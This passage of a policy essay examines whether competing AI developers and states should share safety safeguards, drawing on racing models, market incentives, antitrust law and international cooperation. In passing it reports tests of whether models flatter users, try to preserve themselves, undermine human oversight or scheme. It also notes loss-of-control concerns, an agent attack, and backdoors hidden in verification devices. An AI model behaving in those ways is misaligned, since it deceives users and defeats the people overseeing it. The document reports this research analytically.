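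So it matters whether a safeguard makes caution less burdensome or carelessness less dangerous. A similar distinction appears in the quite different model of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises steadily. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows or at least doesn't shrink as the gap between capability and threshold widens.

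Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which the leader eventually waits for safety to catch up. If the danger above the threshold is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. At intermediate danger, either pattern can be an equilibrium, and at high danger only pacing is. Faster safety progress allows pacing to last under a wider range of conditions. But making it less dangerous to be above the threshold favours racing.

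In the model, safety research can achieve only so much without some coordination between the firms. Even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop, racing remains an equilibrium when the danger is low enough. But Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given, so their firms never decide whether to fund or share safety research.

### Safer technology, used sooner

Robert Trager and his co-authors build their models around the trade-off between safety and performance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, analyses a race between two states to use a new technology that would give the first successful user a decisive advantage. Over time, each state may move up through three levels of knowledge. In any period it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands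 better. The most capable version is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The technology is completely safe at the top level of knowledge, which gives each state a reason to wait.

In their example with low enmity, one state starts a level ahead. If each deployment of the most capable version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, the two states can settle on restraint. Neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. At risks between about 17 and 20 per cent, only the laggard holds back entirely while it is behind. Below about 17 per cent, both states immediately deploy the most capable version they have.

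Safety research can therefore make the whole race more dangerous. In the example, a 22 per cent risk per deployment gives roughly a 4 per cent chance that the race ends in disaster. If research cuts the risk per deployment to 16 per cent, the chance of disaster rises to roughly 17 per cent. Even if research cuts the risk per deployment almost to 5 per cent, the lowest value the example allows, the chance of disaster is still about 5 per cent. These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium, and states that failed to coordinate could face a higher chance of disaster.

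In this model, greater enmity between states makes the race more dangerous but also makes safety research more useful. States desperate to win will deploy risky AI anyway, so making it safer mostly reduces risk. Moderately hostile states would otherwise hold back, and a partial safety improvement can tempt them to deploy it too. This is awkward for governments that want to share safety knowledge, because it is easiest to share with friendly countries.

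Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to wait to share a safety method until it greatly reduces the risk of the most powerful systems, but they don't conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret. They also suggest that researchers could focus on making a weaker technology safer, so that states choose it over a stronger and riskier one. They report similar results when there are more than two racers, when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, and when no level of knowledge makes the technology completely safe.

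The states in the model choose among only a few versions of the technology, which is probably one reason a small improvement in safety can change their behaviour so abruptly. In a smoother model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, each level of safety corresponds to a maximum level of performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company build the same product at less risk, but also lets it build a more powerful and riskier one. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of this model with Trager, describes a case in which everyone receives the breakthrough and deployed systems end up as risky as before.

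Companies can't always trade safety for performance. Some may already be close to what the group calls the performance boundary, where further gains in performance cost too much to be worth pursuing. If safety becomes cheaper, these companies become safer because they have little reason to pursue more performance instead. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary, while cautious ones can still gain performance by taking more risk. As in the other models, a small improvement is most likely to help where developers are already reckless. For cautious developers, the improvement may have to be large enough to bring them to the boundary before it helps.

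Modeling Cooperation expresses much less concern than *Safety Not Guaranteed* that sharing could increase total risk. The group says that total risk can rise in its model only under restrictive assumptions, including one about exactly how performance decides the winner, and considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It expects that competition may cancel much or all of the benefit of a safety breakthrough but will rarely turn it into a net harm. That seems the more plausible general expectation, though it is based on a judgment about the assumptions rather than data on AI companies.

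### Evidence from people and markets

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefits of car safety rules by driving less carefully. Economists have disputed the size of this effect, known as offsetting behaviour, ever since. Modeling Cooperation mentions seatbelts and bicycle helmets as cases where people offset only part of the benefit. The group adds that offsetting may be greater with emerging technologies because companies take risks to beat their rivals and because much of the harm falls on others. Competing companies can pressure each other to take more risks, which drivers wearing seatbelts don't usually do.

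*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence about that pressure. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain the pattern. This supports the assumption that rivalry makes people take more risk, but it does not show whether they would offset the benefit of a better safeguard by taking more risk.

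Races also differ in who bears the harm from an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other businesses, which bear costs when the model is unsafe. The provider can charge more for a safer model, and competition among the businesses generally leads it to invest more in safety. This fits harms that fall on customers and that they notice. In *Racing to the Precipice* and its successors, by contrast, the prize goes to one competitor and a disaster hurts everybody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes commercial pressure against caution, since a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Real developers face both kinds of incentive, and a safeguard against errors that annoy customers may spread with little offsetting even while developers race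 to build more dangerous systems.

### Safeguards, capabilities and the right to know who is ahead

The information results in *Racing to the Precipice* are about teams learning each other's capability, and so who is likely to win. They are not an argument against sharing safeguards, because a developer can publish a method for detecting deception in a model without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough. Test results are harder to separate from information about capability, because a report that a new model passed a demanding safety test may also reveal to rivals what the model can do.

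Even information about capability doesn't always increase risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) points out that a competitor who overestimates a rival may cut corners unnecessarily to keep up. Better information may show a competitor that it is too far behind to keep trying, or it may reveal a close race and cause both sides to abandon caution. In the paper's model, public information is less risky overall than private information unless a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, even the smallest lead always wins, which helps explain that paper's pessimistic conclusions about information.

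Competitors that want to slow down together also need to know whether their rivals are slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other stopped too. The race ends at a predictable point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, but it may continue until disaster is certain if the news arrives too slowly. When the firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can also backfire, because each may wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes safe again only if detection is faster still. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly finds that restraint is harder when firms hide internal capabilities until release, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

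Publishing capability research could in theory remove the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers passing through a period of rapid AI progress. If they race, they get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the limit, without needing a rule. Gan notes that real publication falls well short of this because developers release findings late, withhold some and also inform foreign rivals.

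In the same model, making every developer use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 per cent, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent if they keep racing. Gan's numbers are illustrative and depend on an assumed 75 per cent starting risk taken from another group's scenario. They suggest that extra safety work can be well worth doing in a race but achieve much less than slowing down.

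Countries could instead share knowledge on condition that the recipient accepts limits on its AI development. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a technology leader that shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return stays out of the most dangerous research. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. The leader has a reason to keep its promise because the laggard keeps learning and could rejoin the race. When the prize for winning is large, though, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, but a similar condition could apply to sharing safeguards. If the developers who halved their accident risk had also agreed to make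 fewer than ten releases a year, expected accidents would have fallen.

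## The case for treating safeguards as a competitive advantage

A good safeguard can win customers, recruits and government contracts. A leader that shares one loses part of that advantage, even if a rival agrees to restraint in return. Opponents of sharing can also argue that the world is better off when safeguards stay private, because competition over safety will produce more of them than a duty to share would.

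### How competition could make AI safer

Companies in many industries pay for safety because their customers want it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains when this works. A company has to know how safe its product is, and buyers have to be able to find out, either before the sale or from the harm the product does afterwards. Buyers will then avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it. The company that sells it may also lose its reputation, face lawsuits or bring about stricter regulation.

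AI agents that carry out tasks for businesses nearly meet these conditions. A bank can test how often strangers trick each supplier's agent into making a payment, and it cares about the result because it bears the loss. But requiring the safest supplier to give its method to every competitor would create the conflict Arrow described between producing knowledge and spreading it. The conflict is stronger for safeguards that attackers learn to defeat, because somebody has to keep paying for replacements.

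The AI company Anthropic also argues that when safety work gives one company an advantage, competitors may copy it. It calls this the "race to the top". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Anthropic invested early in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, when the work had no commercial use. Some researchers joined the company because of it, and competitors who wanted to hire such people built interpretability teams too. Anthropic then had to find another way to stand out, but Amodei counted this as a success because the practice had spread across the industry.

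Published safety frameworks seem to have spread in a similar way. In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. However, the British government had already asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so the dates are consistent with either imitation or government pressure.

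The argument about exclusive returns conflicts with the argument about imitation, because rivals can't copy a safeguard that is kept secret. A developer can partly satisfy both by publishing what its safeguard achieves but not how it works. Competitors then know the problem can be solved, but they have to find the method themselves, and their users go without the safeguard in the meantime. That delay may be acceptable when the failures are small and the method is easy to rediscover.

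### What buyers cannot see

Customers are much worse at judging the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a competitor has a 1 in 100 chance. After five years, there is about a 95 per cent chance that neither has caused one, and until one does, a buyer cannot tell from their records that the second system is ten times as dangerous.

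Askell and colleagues also doubt that buyers could judge how risky a product is by examining it, since even its developers find neural networks hard to interpret. A company that is wrongly confident in its own system will unintentionally spend too little on safety.

A company also doesn't gain sales by protecting people who are not its customers. For example, Askell and colleagues note that a biased tool for assessing defendants harms the defendants more than it harms the court that bought it.

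One company's accident can also hurt its competitors, because frightened customers and legislators may not distinguish between them. The American nuclear industry recognised this after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice among operators. Askell and colleagues report that the institute is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. They suggest this may be because the institute works with a government regulator that can impose meaningful penalties.

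Aviation is the usual example of competitors who share safety knowledge. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited it as a precedent when he defended safety talks with competitors in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. In the United States, airlines, aircraft makers and the aviation regulator have pooled safety data since the late 1990s through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The team says its work helped cut the risk of dying on a commercial flight by 83 per cent within a decade. The companies still compete on price, comfort and fuel use.

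But an aircraft maker can't get ahead by skipping safety certification, because airlines can't legally carry passengers in an uncertified plane. Crashes are also hard to hide, and official investigators establish their causes. Even so, Boeing sold a display of certain sensor readings on its 737 MAX as an optional extra, and false readings from one of those sensors set off the failures that led to the model's two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Aviation is good evidence that competitors will share safety data when the law already sets a minimum standard for all of them, but weaker evidence that they would do so without one.

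### Safeguards as a national advantage

Governments have their own reasons to keep safeguards to themselves. An army can't rely on an AI system that an enemy can mislead by planting false instructions in the documents it reads. The first country to prevent this reliably could deploy such systems sooner and give them more important work, so sharing the method with a rival would strengthen the rival's army. Safeguards could also give a country an advantage in civilian life if people adopt AI faster when they trust it. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution as saying that the history of technology shows adoption depends partly on public trust.

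Military buyers do not value every kind of safeguard, though. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense agreed with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Lau and Frame (2026) noted in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic was not among them. The company was in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its Claude models, which was still unresolved in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The department could reject limits on how it uses a model while still wanting protection against malfunction or theft. S. 5601 would require large AI suppliers to report how they protect their models from theft and tampering, and to notify the department within 72 hours of any acute national security risk. If it became law, good security would help a company win military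 contracts.

A country also has less reason to keep a safeguard secret if foreign AI systems without it could harm that country, as with a method for stopping AI from helping to design a pathogen.

Governments that see AI as a race often treat safety as a burden. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want their country to remove rules that slow its developers, so that it can reach the most powerful AI first and deal with the risks afterwards from a position of strength. The paper argues that this strategy would fail even if national security were the only goal, because it depends on three false assumptions.

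Abiri disputes three assumptions behind deregulating AI to get ahead of other countries. The first is that a lead will last. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is that regulation slows innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that moving faster makes a country more secure. He argues that deregulation would leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, and to AI-assisted biological weapons after that. Eventually it would encourage them to deploy systems they can't control. Because every country faces the same temptation, each one's attempt to get ahead makes all of them less safe.

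The evidence for these replies is uneven. The claim that the gap is shrinking rests on benchmark scores published in early 2025, and commentators no longer agree that China is close behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on Amodei's September 2026 essay, thought China was too far behind for a Western slowdown to put the lead at risk. To show that regulation attracts money, Abiri cites a 15 per cent rise in funding for financial technology firms that entered a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the regulator may relax some rules. That is weak evidence of how binding rules affect frontier developers. Abiri's reply on security is the strongest, since a country can harm itself with an unsafe system however far ahead it is.

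Abiri's replies in defense of regulation give countries reasons both to share what they learn from it and to withhold it. If AI capabilities spread within months, rivals will soon have dangerous systems whether or not they have good safeguards, which is a reason to help them with the safeguards. But if good rules make a country richer and more innovative, a government that cares only about its own lead has a reason to keep the lessons to itself.

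### Five factors that make cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues ask when competing companies would all choose to develop AI responsibly. They call this cooperation, though the companies go on competing in everything else. Each company is either careful or careless, and p is the probability it gives to the other being careful. It does better by being careful when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

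where a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless.

Suppose the payoffs are a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. Being careful is then the better choice if 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), so each company must be more than 67 per cent sure that the other will be careful. The table shows how the five factors affect this threshold, changing one number at a time.

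| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | p rises | 67%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful one costs less | b rises from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Being the only careless one gains less | c falls from 3 to 2 | 50% |
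| Shared downside | Mutual carelessness is worse | d falls from 2 to 1 | 50% |

If being the only careless company were worth 5, trust could not keep both companies careful, because each would gain by cutting corners whatever the other did. A close race raises the payoff for carelessness, while fines and liability lower it. Askell and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why drug companies don't abandon safety to reach the market first. Law and customers have raised the lowest standard a company can get away with.

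Sharing a safeguard can affect several of the five factors at once. If it lowers a company's safety costs, a careful company gains more or loses less whatever its competitor does. Sharing test results can build trust, because it lets competitors check that a company has been careful. Askell and colleagues recommend joint work on common research problems. They also recommend correcting companies' mistaken beliefs about each other's interests, opening more of their development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards.

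The model leaves out repeated dealings, which usually make cooperation easier because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. It also assumes that each company can tell what the other is doing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and a competitor that can't tell has less reason to comply.

### What companies share and what they keep

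Competitors can learn from a company's safety framework what it intends to do, but not how to build the safeguards it promises. Companies have also released some working tools. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, an open-source program in which AI agents hold many conversations with a model and flag worrying behaviour. The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that sort content according to a written policy. Companies lose little competitive advantage by releasing such tools, and a test becomes more useful to its inventor when other companies' results are comparable.

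More sensitive exchanges go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Only members receive this information, so it is a club good, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share.

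The most detailed public example of cooperation between two competitors came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each relaxed some of its models' external safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic used simulated situations to test whether four OpenAI models would flatter users, help with misuse, try to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested how two Claude models handled conflicting instructions and attempts to bypass their safeguards, and whether they invented facts or schemed.

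Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful requests. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well, but their safeguards were easier to bypass than o3's. On questions designed to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

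Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better than the other's. The exercise also covered only models that customers could already use, so neither company had to reveal what it was building next. The companies remained rivals throughout. Weeks before the results appeared, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service but had promised to keep access open for safety tests.

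Companies reveal less about models they have not released. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been "fully transparent" about losing control of such models (ARI, 2026). Companies sometimes explicitly give competition as a reason for withholding information. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, although it also said that this reasoning could help people monitor a model.

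Some companies share safety benefits only with selected partners. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives a consortium exclusive access to a powerful model called Mythos Preview to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. Members also share best practices with each other. There are security reasons for limiting access to the model, but the arrangement also gives members protection that their competitors lack.

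### Anthropic's new condition for pausing

In its original scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked the safeguards that a more capable model required. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

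The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone loses ground, and if a less careful competitor takes its place, the world may be no safer. But if two closely matched companies both adopted Anthropic's condition, neither would have to pause, because neither would have a significant lead. Formal models find the danger greatest in such close races. The condition also gives a company a reason to withhold anything that helps its rivals catch up, since a smaller lead makes a pause less likely. A shared safeguard could have the opposite effect if it removed the need to pause.

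Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause also somewhat weakens the race-to-the-top argument. If competitors had matched the promise, the company would have had less reason to withdraw it. Competitors copied the practice of publishing a framework more readily than they copied this promise, the framework's most demanding commitment.

### Amodei's call for coordination

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety work could catch up. He cited the increasing use of AI to build better AI and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company that July. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his plan. First, companies would give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others.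 Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, such as requiring a model that can break into computer systems to pass certain tests before its development continues. Finally, authoritarian countries would join, and inspections would verify that everyone complied.

Evaluators embedded in a company could report incidents and check its safety claims, which would address the lack of trust that Askell and colleagues describe. These evaluators would not necessarily share one company's methods with another.

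Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed some version of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman said OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Three days later, Lehane disclosed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

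Investors and governments were less welcoming. AI-related shares fell worldwide on the next trading day (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The fall suggests that shareholders expected a slowdown to cost them money. President Trump rejected the idea, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

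Critics at home also asked who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that costly rules would protect large companies from new competitors. It also quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow down, because regulation would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. Such regulation would reduce the advantage of being the only careless company, and it would not rely on a private agreement.

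### What antitrust law allows

An agreement between competitors may also be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and would then probably not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

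Sharing safety knowledge is much easier to defend under antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares it with the exchange of cybersecurity information, which the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause problems if companies kept to technical threats and defences. By that standard, AI developers should be able to share reports of incidents, weaknesses in models, malicious uses and defensive techniques. They come closer to breaking the law when they discuss prices, release dates, investment in training or what their models can do.

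Unfortunately, some of the most useful safety information is in the second group, because test results can also reveal what a model can do. Companies could reduce the legal risk by sending such findings through an independent body that removes commercial details, though some findings would make little sense without those details.

Uncertainty may discourage sharing even where the law permits it. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central, had not replaced them by July 2026. A 1984 law, since expanded, requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and limits damages for companies that notify the government of their projects. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for agreements to slow down.

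Companies and officials disagree about how much the law needs to change. Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver for its safety talks, while Amodei wanted one so that companies could discuss joint limits on development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Separating knowledge sharing from limits on development resolves part of the disagreement, because only the limits clearly need new legal protection.

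Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected that the companies wanted to keep out challengers and called their request "moat digging". His predecessor Lina Khan said existing law could already deal with dangerous products, and Jonathan Kanter, a former Justice Department antitrust chief, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion has some basis, because if leading companies jointly decide how safe a model must be, they can influence whether a smaller competitor may sell one.

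Officials at the Justice Department preferred guidance to an exemption. They were considering an updated statement on AI safety, and companies can already ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. Such assurances are quicker to obtain than a new law. However, they do not bind courts or private parties who might sue, which helps explain why companies would still want a statute.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the exemption would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier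 in the year. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A cybersecurity law offers a precedent. Since 2015 it has protected companies from liability when they voluntarily share technical information about threats and defences. But it was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a campaign by 35 business associations to extend it through the same defence bill.

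The Banks–Schiff exemption would make it easier for American companies to share safety knowledge with each other, partly to defend themselves against Chinese competitors. It would not require them to share it with anyone else, and it could not protect them from competition law in other countries.

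## Which safety knowledge rivals can share

Even if American companies can legally share safety knowledge with each other, their government may not want any of it to reach China. The usual objection is that a rival could use safety research to build more powerful AI, pick up secrets from the people it works with, or use a joint project as an opportunity for sabotage.

Governments have sometimes shared safety knowledge with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that this was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing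 sensitive information about the weapons.

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety, much more than their governments have. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical work. Verification mechanisms check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as safety frameworks. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that researchers use, and evaluations are methods for testing models. The table shows how the paper rates each area on four risks.

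| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI capabilities worldwide | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Improves a rival's capabilities relative to one's own | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Reveals other sensitive information | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Moderate | Moderate |
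| Gives a partner openings for harm | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Advancing capabilities worldwide.** Some safety methods also make models perform better. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A country that wants such a gain for itself will not want to develop it jointly, and if the gain is dangerous enough, the country may forgo the research altogether. Protocols carry little of this risk because they mostly consist of existing knowledge. Verification usually confirms a claim without improving the system, though mathematical methods of checking a model could reveal properties its developers didn't know about. Shared research software could also speed up other AI work, but so much already exists that a little more would probably make little difference.

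**Helping a rival catch up.** Sharing a method can help a country that is behind even if the leader learns nothing from it. This is the main problem with sharing evaluations of dangerous abilities. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. A developer that wants a dangerous ability can also use a good test to measure its progress.

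**Revealing other secrets.** To estimate whether AI could attack a country's power grid, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre may also see how its owner protects it. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors of AI facilities could work under similar limits. Tests for false or biased content are much easier to share, since they need little secret knowledge.

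A country that helps to build a verification device could hide a backdoor that makes it falsely report compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest making backdoors harder to hide by developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Shared computers are riskier because a partner could use them to build something harmful. The danger with protocols is mostly political, because countries and companies have long tried to write international standards that favour themselves.

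Verification and protocols are the most suitable areas for rivals to share, for different reasons. Rivals can agree beforehand on exactly which claim to verify, so the check need not reveal much else, and each is more likely to trust a mechanism it helped design. Verification would also support any agreement to slow down, but many of the methods don't work yet. Bucknall and colleagues describe formal verification by mathematical proof as inadequate for language models, and methods for verifying the use of computing power as still in their early stages.

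Protocols are safe for rivals to share largely because they contain little that is new. If two countries write down only what both already know, neither learns much from the document, but both gain from agreeing on it. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, lets them compare records they collected separately. More ambitious protocols are possible, such as a standard for protecting model weights that doesn't disclose any company's own defences.

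The ratings are the paper's own judgements of the risks of cooperation, and they don't measure how much each area would contribute to safety. Some of the low ratings depend on partners avoiding the most sensitive topics. Still, no rating is worse than moderate, which suggests that the security objection is too broad if it rules out all cooperation. The Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda from 2025, also seeks safety work that serves competitors' common interests. The objection is probably strongest for research on alignment and on how models work inside, but the paper rates neither.

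### When safety research makes models more capable

Some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, or requires powerful systems to carry out. This problem is called safety–capability entanglement. Blomquist and colleagues try to sort safety work by how entangled it is. They consider tools for detecting harmful content, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms separable from capabilities. They see alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing very capable systems as tightly coupled to capabilities.

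This line is hard to draw by argument alone. They put evaluation frameworks on both of their lists, because only some evaluations require sophisticated AI reasoning. They give interpretability as an example of entanglement, because understanding a model better may help people build more powerful applications. Yet they later name interpretability tools among the work that countries could credibly separate from capabilities.

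Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured part of the problem instead. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is easy to do if a safety benchmark mostly measures capability. To find out which benchmarks do, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that best captures the differences between models. If B is the table of scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is

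(B · PC₁)ᵢ

The capabilities score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. The last step compared how this score and each safety benchmark ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

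| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on overseeing advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
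| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so the first four benchmarks in the table were no more distinct from general capability than an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

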